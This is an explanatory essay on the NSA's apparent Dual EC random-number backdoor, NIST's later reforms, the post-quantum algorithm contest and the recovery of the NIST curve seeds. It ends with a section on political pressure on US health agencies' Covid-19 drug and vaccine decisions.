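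Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, also reported the problem to the financial standards committee in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices using them to be eligible for certification. NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but recommended the NSA's points and required them for certification.

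The next warning was about bias, a tendency to produce some numbers more often than others. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST that the output was more biased than Johnson had acknowledged. Two months later Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in the Netherlands, published a better attack and concluded that the generator was insecure. The bias had little practical effect, but a random number generator should not fail a statistical test.

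The bias arises because Dual EC drops too few bits. Each 240-bit output could come from any of 65,536 full numbers, about half of which belong to points on the curve. The exact count varies between outputs, typically by about 0.4% by a rough calculation, and outputs with a higher count appear more often. Dropping 128 bits instead of 16 would make this variation negligible. It would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker who knew *d* would have had about 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to test.

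NIST did not fix the problem. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of seven outside experts whose assessments NIST published (NIST 2014), found that the NSA had said the fix was unnecessary and that NIST had accepted this. The lateness of Gjøsteen's paper does not explain the decision, because NIST acted on other comments that arrived after the deadline and was still editing the standard in May.

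In March 2007 NIST revised the generator in a way that made a backdoor more useful. Programs can mix extra data, such as the time, into the state. The 2006 version mixed this data into the old state, *s*, which an attacker with *d* does not know. The revision first replaces *s* with the *x*-coordinate of *sP*, which the attacker does know, so the attacker only has to guess the extra data. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this without helping an attacker.

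Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow made the problem widely known in August 2007, in a short talk at Crypto, a leading cryptography conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of Wired never to use Dual EC. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the generator.

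### A rejected generator in dozens of products

Most academic cryptographers considered Dual EC dead by the end of 2007. Among other faults, it was about a hundred times slower than the standard's other three generators, even with every known improvement. But software companies did not necessarily share this view. NIST told its reviewers that more than 50 certified products included Dual EC, although many of them may never have used it.

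The most important product that used Dual EC was BSAFE, a collection of encryption software that RSA Security sold to other companies. BSAFE used Dual EC by default, so programmers who did not choose a generator got the one cryptographers had warned against. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, responded in early 2014 that the company sold its encryption tools mainly to the federal government and its suppliers, and that making Dual EC the default had helped it meet certification requirements. His response does not explain why RSA chose the slowest of the standard's four generators.

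The US government had also brought Dual EC into an international standard. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had its own draft on random numbers, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. The standard ISO published in 2005 contained the generator.

On 5 September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a $250-million-a-year NSA programme to make commercial encryption products easier for the agency to exploit, partly by influencing standards. According to The New York Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness that the two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. The agency had privately called its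 work on the international standard "a challenge in finesse".

Within five days NIST strongly advised people to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for public comment. New evidence that the NSA had a programme for weakening standards had made it much harder to assume that the agency had chosen the points innocently, although the mathematics had not changed since Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

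### How much an attack would cost

Someone who knows *d* may still be unable to read web traffic, because a real connection may not reveal a full 240 bits of output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, measured how hard it would be to attack TLS, the system that protects most web connections. They did not know *d* for the official points, so they created points with a *d* they knew, put these into four widely used software libraries, and tried to recover the keys from recorded connections.

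| Software library | What the attacker had to guess | Longest time on 16 processors |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE, C version | 16 bits | about 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE, Java version | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections recorded | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection recorded | about 34 bits | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL after a repair, server's process number unknown | 16 bits, the time in microseconds and the process number | 83 minutes |

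The times differ because of small programming choices. A TLS server normally sends 224 random bits in one public field, which leaves 32 of the 256 bits to guess, and each extra bit doubles the work. The C version of BSAFE produced two consecutive public fields from the same stretch of output, so an attacker could join them and guess only 16 bits. OpenSSL mixed in extra data each time it asked for random numbers, and the attacker had to guess this too.

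An intelligence agency would easily have enough computing power for any of these attacks. About 1,000 processors could complete most of them within a minute. The attacker can also record traffic and decrypt it years later, without doing anything the people communicating would notice.

The certified version of OpenSSL contained a bug that shut Dual EC down as soon as a program tried to use it. The laboratory's certification tests missed the bug because it did not appear in test mode. Since Dual EC did not work in OpenSSL, probably nobody was using it there.

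Checkoway and colleagues found that none of their attacks depended on the 2007 revision, although the attack on OpenSSL came close to doing so. The revision is therefore weaker evidence of a plot than it first appears. They also pointed to several proposals to make TLS connections reveal more random data. One, Extended Random, came from a 2008 draft that the Defense Department had requested and an NSA employee had helped to write. It would have reduced the computation needed to attack the Java version of BSAFE by a factor of about 65,000.

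The draft argued that the existing 224 bits were too few for high-security systems. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014), a web page by cryptographers who study the affair, reports finding no way that the proposal improves security. It suggests that the NSA either mistakenly thought the change would help or wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. Internet engineers never adopted the proposal as a standard, though RSA built it into BSAFE as an option.

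In April 2014, Checkoway and colleagues published a demonstration that the backdoor attack worked in real life, using points they had generated themselves. The next month Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA who was unimpressed by talk of a backdoor, said he had challenged critics to produce such a demonstration and that nobody had.

### The altered constant at Juniper

An apparent real-world use of the design emerged in December 2015, when Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies use these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices over the internet.

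The code created two security holes. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) traced the more sophisticated one to a change in one of the Dual EC points. It allowed someone who knew the matching secret number to decrypt VPN traffic just by listening to it. Whoever changed the point did not need the NSA's secret number, if there was one, because they could replace *Q* with a point of their own. The other hole was an ordinary backdoor in the software that checked passwords, according to Maskiewicz, who wrote a thesis on the incident.

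Juniper had thought it was safe. It had generated its own *Q* instead of using the official one, and it used Dual EC's output only as input to a second generator, which should have hidden the information an attacker needs. But the trade magazine CIO reported that an independent researcher, Willem Pinckaers, had found an error in the code meant to connect the two generators. The error, which was there before anyone changed *Q*, made ScreenOS use the raw output of Dual EC.

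The Juniper case weakens a common defence of secret government access, that only the government could use it. Rivest, one of the seven reviewers, described the Dual EC backdoor as one that only its creator could open, as long as the creator kept the secret. At Juniper, someone apparently got in by changing a constant. The altered generator would have passed the same statistical tests as the original, so customers had no easy way to notice. The case does not show that the official points contain a backdoor, and Juniper did not identify the attackers.

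### What is proved and what is inferred

Anyone can verify mathematically that a person who knows *d* can recover the generator's state, so a backdoor was possible. Experiments in 2014 proved that this works on real software.

Johnson's email makes it likely that someone at the NSA once had the secret number *d*. If *Q* was the public key for a random private key, whoever generated it must have had that private key, at least briefly. An honest designer would have destroyed it. No published document shows that the NSA kept it, and nobody has produced *d* for the official points. Outsiders cannot tell from the points whether anyone knows *d*, because points with a known *d* look like any others.

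The evidence that the NSA planted a backdoor is circumstantial but strong. The agency supplied the generator's points, prevented discussion of a safer way to generate them, and opposed a fix for the generator's bias that would also have made a backdoor useless. It reportedly paid a company to make the generator the default, and its documents described a programme for weakening standards.

George's innocent explanation is that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use, that nobody else was likely to choose something so ugly and slow, and that others could use any points they liked. This fits poorly with the rule that certified products had to use the NSA's points, and even worse with the reported payment to RSA. Protecting existing devices is not a convincing reason for the rule either. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, pointed out that two computers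 can communicate even if they use different random number generators. NIST could therefore have accepted other points without making any existing device obsolete.

The reviewers disagreed about intent. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it almost certain that the standard contained a backdoor for the NSA, and Felten thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately weakened the generator. Nadiya Kostyuk and Susan Landau treat the question as settled, writing in *Dueling Over DUAL_EC_DRBG* (2022) that Snowden's disclosures revealed that the NSA had subverted the standard.

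There is much less evidence against NIST than against the NSA. Felten concluded that NIST's staff had believed in good faith that there was no backdoor. Preneel called NIST negligent but said that he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit. The reviewers had not seen all of the original documents. On the available evidence, the NSA probably planted a backdoor and NIST probably did not know.

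### What dependence on the NSA did to NIST's judgement

NIST had no elliptic curve experts on its staff when it wrote the standard. In an internal draft, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" at the passage on the security of generators like Dual EC and, a little further on, "I'm really blowing smoke here." He asked Johnson, another colleague or "one of the NSA guys" to check the passage.

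Kelsey was open about what he did not know, but the people he could ask for help included staff at the NSA, which had designed Dual EC. NIST's small team was also short of time. It concentrated on the parts of the standard it understood best, including two generators of its own, and left Dual EC largely to the NSA.

The committee's habits made the problem worse. Standards committees work by compromise, and Felten observed that they often accept a proposal if one member is determined to have it and the others think it harmless. NIST then adopted much of the committee's text without examining it again. Kelsey also blames a close-knit group of editors who dismissed or played down outside criticism, and poor records of how they had dealt with it.

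The NSA had given NIST good advice before, sometimes without explaining it. In the 1970s it influenced changes to the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, which made outsiders suspicious. Years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful method of breaking ciphers and realized that the changed tables protected against it. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened the standard. NIST therefore had some reason both to trust and to doubt unexplained advice from the NSA.

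UN weapons inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where they relied on American intelligence they could not gather themselves. An institution in this position can still ask for evidence its own staff can check. NIST could have asked the NSA for points that anyone could verify, even without understanding elliptic curves as well as the NSA did. The appendix to NIST's own standard required verifiable points from users who generated their own, but NIST made an exception for the NSA. Felten said that NIST could easily have chosen new points itself in a public ceremony.

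NIST later told the reviewers that it had asked whether it thought the generator had a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to include a generator that could have one. Ferguson's warning was enough to decide against including it, but to decide whether a backdoor existed, NIST had to judge the NSA's honesty.

NIST missed the problem because it lacked expertise, but it kept the generator after others had described the problem because it deferred to the NSA. NIST knew by then that the points could hide a backdoor, but it gave more weight to the NSA's assurances and the NSA's wish to protect existing devices.

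Felten argued that including Dual EC would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been honest, because the possibility of a backdoor was enough to put people off the standard. Rivest noted in NIST's review that few people may have used Dual EC, but that other standards NIST had developed with the NSA now needed critical review too.

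## How NIST tried to regain cryptographers' trust, 2013 to 2026

NIST advised people to stop using the Dual EC generator, then removed it from a revised draft of the standard in April 2014 and published the final version in June 2015. Removing it did little to settle doubts about the other standards NIST had developed with the NSA.

The suspicion soon affected unrelated work. In 2012 NIST had picked Keccak as the winner of a public contest for a new hash function, a formula that turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. In August 2013 NIST proposed making Keccak faster by lowering some of its very large security margins, and Keccak's designers supported the idea. After the Snowden reports appeared a month later, many cryptographers saw the proposal as another attempt to weaken a standard, and NIST dropped the proposal that autumn.

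### The 2014 review

In February 2014 NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked its standing advisory board to have outside experts examine how the institute made encryption standards. The seven experts the board recruited were Felten, Lipner, Preneel, Rivest, Vint Cerf of Google, Ellen Richey of Visa and Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute. Federal rules on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one.

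No one from the NSA attended the main meeting, according to the minutes that NIST published with the review. The minutes also show that the experts could not read the correspondence between NIST and the NSA until the NSA had cleared it, and that NIST could only ask the NSA to hurry.

The experts disagreed about the NSA's motives, but all seven commented on NIST's openness, expertise and relationship with the NSA. The board built its July 2014 report around these subjects. It said NIST may ask the NSA for advice but must be "in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". Because NIST had lacked the expertise to judge the NSA's advice on Dual EC, the board told it to hire more cryptographers and call on academics. In a NIST statement, acting director Willie May accepted that the institute had to be able to reach its own conclusions about an algorithm.

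The board also wanted NIST to review its legal duty to consult the NSA, which is meant to keep government agencies from adopting conflicting standards. Representative Alan Grayson had proposed abolishing the duty, but Congress kept it.

### New money and written rules

In its February 2015 reply to the board, NIST said it had directed an extra $6 million to cryptography and related security work, partly to hire experts and pay for academic research. It was also rewriting its agreement with the NSA. In March 2016, after two rounds of public comment, NIST completed NISTIR 7977, which described for the first time how the agency makes encryption standards. The process has seven steps, starting with deciding whether a standard is needed and ending with retiring it, and the public can take part in each.

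Before the review, some of the NSA's comments on draft standards never entered the public record, and NIST did not always name the NSA employees who had contributed. NIST now promised to publish every comment on a draft, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it, in which case it would disclose as much as it could. People could also appeal a decision if they thought NIST had broken its own procedure, but not if they only thought the algorithm was bad.

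These rules would have made Dual EC harder to standardize, though perhaps not impossible. NIST would have had to publish Gjøsteen's criticism of the generator's bias and explain its response. But a rule about comments on drafts might not have exposed the most revealing evidence, Johnson's private email about the point *Q*.

Some of the experts' technical advice had less effect. They had recommended that NIST generate new elliptic curves in public, because the NSA had supplied the existing ones without explaining where they came from. NIST replied that it knew of no attack on those curves and would consult cryptographers about them. In 2023 it added several curves designed by academics to its list and kept the NSA's.

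### The post-quantum competition

NIST's most convincing attempt to regain trust was a contest for algorithms designed by outsiders. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, could break both elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, an older method. Both protect much of the internet, so NIST needed replacements that ordinary computers could run, known as post-quantum cryptography. It announced the contest in 2016 and called for entries that December.

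NIST had run a similar contest before the scandal to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which a Belgian design won in 2000. AES is now the most widely used cipher. A committee had produced Dual EC without such a contest.

Each entry had to include a full specification, working software, an estimate of its security and an account of the known attacks. NIST posted the entries online, and cryptographers tried to break them and published their attacks. Many had submitted entries themselves, so they had good reason to look for flaws in rival designs. After each round, NIST issued a report explaining which designs it had kept.

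| Date | Designs in the contest |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | 69 |
| January 2019 | 26 |
| July 2020 | 15 (7 finalists and 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | 4 winners, with 4 others kept for further study |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes standards for 3 of the winners |

Researchers broke several entries within weeks, and two others after years of scrutiny. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed how to forge signatures in Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, with a weekend of computation on a laptop. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE and three other designs for further study. Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru in Belgium published an attack that recovered the key of SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

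The main winner was Kyber, which NIST's standard calls ML-KEM. Two computers use it to agree on a secret key. Its security depends on the extreme difficulty of solving hundreds of simultaneous equations when each answer contains a small random error. Without the errors, a computer could solve them easily. Kyber has no fixed constants like the two points in Dual EC. Each user's computer makes new equations with a public formula, so the designers could not choose equations whose solution they knew.

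People who distrust NIST can check much of this themselves. They can read the attacks, run the software and compare NIST's reasons for dropping a design with the published evidence. But the contest cannot prove that a winner is secure. The idea behind SIKE had withstood scrutiny since 2011 when two people found the flaw. The contest also does not require the NSA to share what it knows. If the agency secretly found a weakness in a leading entry, it could keep quiet and let the design win, without having to plant one.

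### The NSA's ciphers at ISO

Other countries' experts remained wary of anything the NSA had designed. In June 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with little computing power, such as sensors. The United States later proposed them to ISO, the international standards body that had accepted Dual EC in 2005.

Reuters reported in September 2017 that delegates from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, cited the Snowden documents and said, "I don't trust the designers." The NSA dropped the weaker versions, but ISO's encryption experts rejected the rest in April 2018. Tomer Ashur, a member of the Belgian delegation, complained that the NSA had not given the technical explanations that experts expected.

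Academic cryptographers had studied Simon and Speck for years and broken only simplified versions, yet delegates gave more weight to who had designed the ciphers. But another ISO committee included both in standards for radio tags later in 2018.

The episode is better evidence about the NSA's credibility than about NIST's. NIST held its own contest to choose a cipher for small devices, and in 2023 it picked Ascon, which a team of European researchers had designed. That choice caused no comparable fight, so experts who had rejected the NSA's ciphers were apparently willing to accept one chosen through a NIST contest.

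### Bernstein's objections to Kyber

Daniel Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who documented the Dual EC affair, has been the contest's most persistent critic. In March 2022 he asked NIST for its records on the NSA's role in the contest, and in August he sued to get them. He told New Scientist in 2023 that the records released by then showed NIST had obscured how much the NSA was involved. NIST has never denied consulting the agency, but says it made the decisions itself.

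Bernstein also argued that NIST had exaggerated the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber. NIST required it to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. Kyber's designers estimated that the best attack would take about 2¹⁵¹ operations, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁵. NIST argued that Kyber-512 met this requirement because the attack would also have to fetch data from an enormous memory, which is slow.

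According to Bernstein, NIST multiplied two amounts of work that it should have added. Suppose each step of an attack needs 1,000 units of work for arithmetic and 1,000,000 for fetching data. The step then takes 1,001,000 units in total, but multiplying the two gives a billion, which makes the attack look about a thousand times harder than it is. Dustin Moody, who led the contest at NIST, answered that the matter was not scientifically certain, that intelligent people could differ and that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis.

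Even the lowest estimate, 2¹³⁵ operations, is far out of reach, because a computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need more than a million billion years to finish. The dispute is about whether NIST applied its own threshold fairly and how much room it left for better attacks. Bernstein was not neutral, because he had helped design competing entries, including one that lost to Kyber. But anyone can check his arithmetic, and NIST itself recommends in the standard that users default to the next size up, which has a larger security margin.

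In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave cryptographers a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical structure that Kyber uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking the smallest version of Kyber this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than known attacks need. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. However, the new attack shows that making Kyber's building blocks larger would add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed.

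This lends some weight to Bernstein's older warning that attackers might one day exploit the algebraic structure in designs like Kyber, but it does not support his complaint about NIST's arithmetic. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommended continuing the move to NIST's new standards, but urged NIST to standardize more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

### Did NIST's standing recover?

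Kostyuk and Landau studied why NIST kept its position after the Dual EC scandal. The scandal made some governments and companies more eager to have their own standards, but a decade later Kostyuk and Landau saw no credible alternative to NIST as a source of internationally trusted encryption. NIST may have regained trust, or people may have kept relying on it only because they had no other option.

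As an alternative to NIST's elliptic curves, many users adopted Curve25519, which Bernstein had designed without the NSA. It became a default in Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp, according to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026). Distrust of NIST cannot fully explain its adoption, because its speed and ease of use also helped. Some governments have also made their own post-quantum choices. South Korea held a contest, China called for algorithms in 2025, and Germany's information security agency recommends FrodoKEM, a more conservative design that NIST did not select.

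The best evidence of recovery comes from OpenSSH, free software that administrators use to control computers remotely. Its developers do not need NIST's approval. In 2022, before NIST had picked a winner, they switched the default to a post-quantum method that Bernstein had co-designed. In 2025 they replaced it with Kyber, citing its speed and its standardization by NIST among their reasons.

OpenSSH and the main web browsers use hybrids, which combine Kyber with Curve25519 so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids protect against undiscovered flaws in new mathematics as well as against a dishonest standard, so they are only weak evidence of distrust. The NSA long preferred Kyber alone, and Bernstein fought proposals to allow this in web encryption.

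Kostyuk and Landau are right that nobody replaced NIST, but its recovery was uneven. Engineers readily adopted the algorithms chosen in its public contest, while many avoided the elliptic curves it had received from the NSA. This suggests the contest did more for NIST's credibility than its new staff and written rules did, although those reforms may have helped it run the contest well.

### Where the curve seeds came from

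The NSA's curves remained under suspicion because each included a number that nobody could explain. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that the main NIST curves have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, and that a bad choice of *b* could in principle make a curve weak. The NSA generated *b* by putting a 160-bit number, called a seed, through a hash function. Nobody can control the output of a hash function, so the agency could not pick a weak *b* directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency would probably have found one after about a million attempts. NIST told the 2014 panel that it could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried.

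Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for the seeds, told Bernstein in 2014 that he had made them by hashing a humorous English sentence, but had forgotten the wording. In 2019 NIST told Steve Weis, who had filed a records request titled *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, that it had no relevant documents. Solinas died in early 2023. That October Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered $12,288 for recovering the sentence, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

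Ten people at Anthropic, including Weis, claimed the prize on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced the solution the next day. Earlier searchers had guessed at jokes. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how an internal version of Claude instead tested whether the seeds had come from a random number generator commonly used in the 1990s. In some seeds, every block of 32 bits began with a zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times. A standard Unix generator produces this pattern because it outputs only 31 bits at a time.

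That generator multiplies its current state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division. Anyone can run it backwards. For example, a small version might multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gets 38 and keeps the remainder, 6. Subtracting 3 from 6 and multiplying by 13, which undoes multiplying by 5, gives 39, and the remainder is 7 again.

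For the main NIST curves, the NSA had used only one byte from each output, so Claude first had to reconstruct the missing bits. It then ran the generator back to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The seed of P-256, the most widely used of the curves, came from a run that started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and the 1,842nd candidate produced P-256.

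Valsorda wrote his own program from this description and got the same seeds, as he reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The match is too unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, so 8,192 candidates per second gives about 2³⁹ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated 160-bit number would be among them is about one in 2¹²¹.

The discovery also rules out the best-known theory of how the NSA could have planted a weakness. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a technique that would have required choosing from about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculated that even if the NSA had been free to pick any starting time in 1997 or 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about 2³⁰ seeds to choose from, roughly a trillion times too few.

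Part of the selection is still unexplained. The program passed over about half of the candidates that would have made suitable curves, including the 876th candidate for P-256. Valsorda suspects a bug or an undocumented check, but neither he nor Anthropic has found the reason. The explanation also does not weaken the evidence of an NSA backdoor in Dual EC.

Most specialists already considered the curves safe, so they had less reason than the wider public to change their minds after the discovery. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the nonprofit that received the prize money and wrote that doubts of this kind erode trust. Valsorda did change his advice, and now preferred the NIST curves to Curve25519. But the answer came from outsiders, 26 years after NIST published the curves, because neither agency had kept a record that could settle the question.

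His new recommendation lasted less than seven weeks. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affected encryption in use. The agency listed the methods to replace, and from that list *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that P-256 and Curve25519 were both probably much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, since the NSA's earlier guidance had already favoured larger curves. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). By 4 December nobody had published the details, as *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) points out. But Bruce Schneier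 had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can exploit it in practice.

An honestly chosen curve can still be weak if all curves of its size are. If Valsorda is right that Curve25519 has the same problem, the NSA did not plant it, because the agency did not design that curve. Wang now suspects that the NSA had found the weakness by 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its list of approved methods for secret information, and kept quiet while the public went on using such curves. The evidence is thin, since the NSA gave the prospect of quantum computers as its reason for the change. But the clock readings from 1997 don't rule this out, because they show only how the NSA made the curves, not what it later learned about breaking them.

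## Drug and vaccine decisions at US health agencies, 2020 to 2026

Few Americans can test a vaccine themselves, the way cryptographers of any political view can test an algorithm by attacking it, and since 2020 Americans have divided by party over whose vaccine advice to believe. Two agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provide most of the federal advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and vaccines companies may sell, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should get which vaccines.

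### Two emergency authorizations

A drug company normally has to show in controlled trials that its product works. In an emergency, the FDA can accept much weaker evidence. The law, as quoted in JURIST's *FDA revokes emergency use authorization for 2 medications to treat COVID-19* (2020), requires only that it be "reasonable to believe" that the product may be effective. The likely benefits must also outweigh the risks.

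On 28 March 2020 the FDA used this power to authorize hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that President Trump had been promoting, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. BARDA, the HHS office that develops and buys medicines for emergencies, had requested the authorization. Its director, Rick Bright, objected to the plan, and HHS moved him to another agency in April. According to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020), one of his complaints was that some doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA answered that it had tested samples of the imported drugs.

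In early June the large British Recovery trial reported that 25.7% of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. In a letter of 15 June, the FDA (2020) withdrew the authorization because it now considered the drugs unlikely to work against Covid-19 and was concerned about heart problems. The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) describes harsh criticism that the original decision had put politics ahead of science. The withdrawal counts in the agency's favour because it went against the president's interest and came within 12 weeks of the authorization.

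The FDA's next mistake was to overstate the benefit of convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered from Covid-19. Trump announced an emergency authorization for the treatment on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention. The FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told reporters that plasma would have saved 35 out of 100 people sick with the disease. He had confused relative risk with absolute risk, as PolitiFact explains.

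The 35% figure came from a Mayo Clinic study in which every patient received plasma. Within a week, 13.7% of patients given plasma with few antibodies died, compared with 8.9% of those given plasma with many. Anacortes Now's *Trump, Hahn Mischaracterize Data on COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* points out that the absolute reduction is 4.8 percentage points, or about five lives per 100 patients. The relative reduction is 4.8 / 13.7, or 35%. Plasma could not have saved 35 in 100 patients that week, because fewer than 14 in 100 would have died even with the low-antibody plasma.

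A relative reduction means little unless people also know the original risk. A treatment that cuts deaths by 35% saves 21 of every 100 patients if 60 would otherwise have died, but only about one in 286 if the original risk of death was 1%.

Even the figure of five lives was doubtful, because the researchers had not randomly assigned patients to the two kinds of plasma. The 35% came from a subgroup they picked out afterwards, as a PLOS blog noted. In 2021 the Recovery trial found that 24% of patients died within 28 days whether or not they received plasma.

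Hahn apologized the next day and called the criticism "entirely justified". Eric Topol, a prominent cardiologist, told NPR (2020) that he couldn't remember such a serious mistake by the FDA or its commissioner. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports milder reactions from two former commissioners. Scott Gottlieb thought the evidence met the legal standard, and Robert Califf wanted Hahn to publish a correction. Gottlieb was probably right about the law, which required only that plasma might help. But the public heard a much stronger claim, one day after Trump accused a "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines and treatments until after the election.

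### Vaccine criteria published in advance

By September 2020 many people feared that the government would rush out a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA responded by publishing its evidence requirements before any company had results.

In June it had said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, and that the lower end of the statistical range around this estimate should be above 30%. The second condition reduces the risk that a vaccine passes by chance. Suppose a trial with two equal groups finds 10 cases among vaccinated people and 20 among those given a placebo. The estimate is 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from below zero to 77%. With 50 and 100 cases, the estimate is still 50%, but the range narrows to between about 30% and 64%. A vaccine that only just reached 50% would therefore pass only if its trial recorded at least about 150 cases.

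In October the FDA added that companies must follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, since most serious side effects appear within that time. The large American trials had begun in late July and each vaccine needed two doses, so no company could meet this condition by election day. After the White House held up the document for weeks, the FDA put the criteria into briefing papers for its outside advisers and published them on 6 October. Trump called the new rule a "political hit job".

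Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December. The final analysis included 8 cases among vaccinated volunteers and 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine easily met the criteria. The FDA had committed to these criteria before it knew which vaccines would meet them. The criteria also gave its staff a public reason to refuse if politicians demanded an earlier decision.

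Some evidence suggests that the timing of vaccine approval mattered to the public. In a survey experiment, *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures* (2021), Scott Bokemper and colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical vaccine. People who read that it was approved a week before the election thought it less safe, and were less willing to take it, than people who read that it was approved a week after. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious diseases, raised confidence among supporters of both parties.

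In Pew Research Center polls, the share of adults who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, then rose to 60% in November. The criteria may have contributed to the rise, but the strong trial results came out just before the November poll and probably mattered more.

### Interference that nobody reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the CDC, the FDA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the HHS emergency preparedness office handled political pressure. GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) found that none of them had procedures that defined political interference in scientific decisions or described how staff should report it.

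The agencies could not identify any formal complaints of political interference from 2010 to 2021. However, employees of the CDC, FDA and NIH told GAO auditors that they had seen what they considered interference and had not reported it, according to KVIA. GAO says that some feared retaliation, some did not know how to report it, and some assumed that their leaders already knew. NTD's *CDC, FDA Workers Observed Incidents of Political Interference* reports that the auditors interviewed 16 employees, which is far too few to show how common interference was. But their accounts show that the lack of complaints does not prove there was no interference.

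Only NIH covered political interference in its staff training. GAO made seven recommendations, mainly for written procedures and training, and HHS accepted them. Such procedures help an employee who sees a political appointee rewriting a finding, but they are less useful when the department's head openly replaces the people who make the findings.

### The CDC under Kennedy

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who advise the CDC on vaccines.

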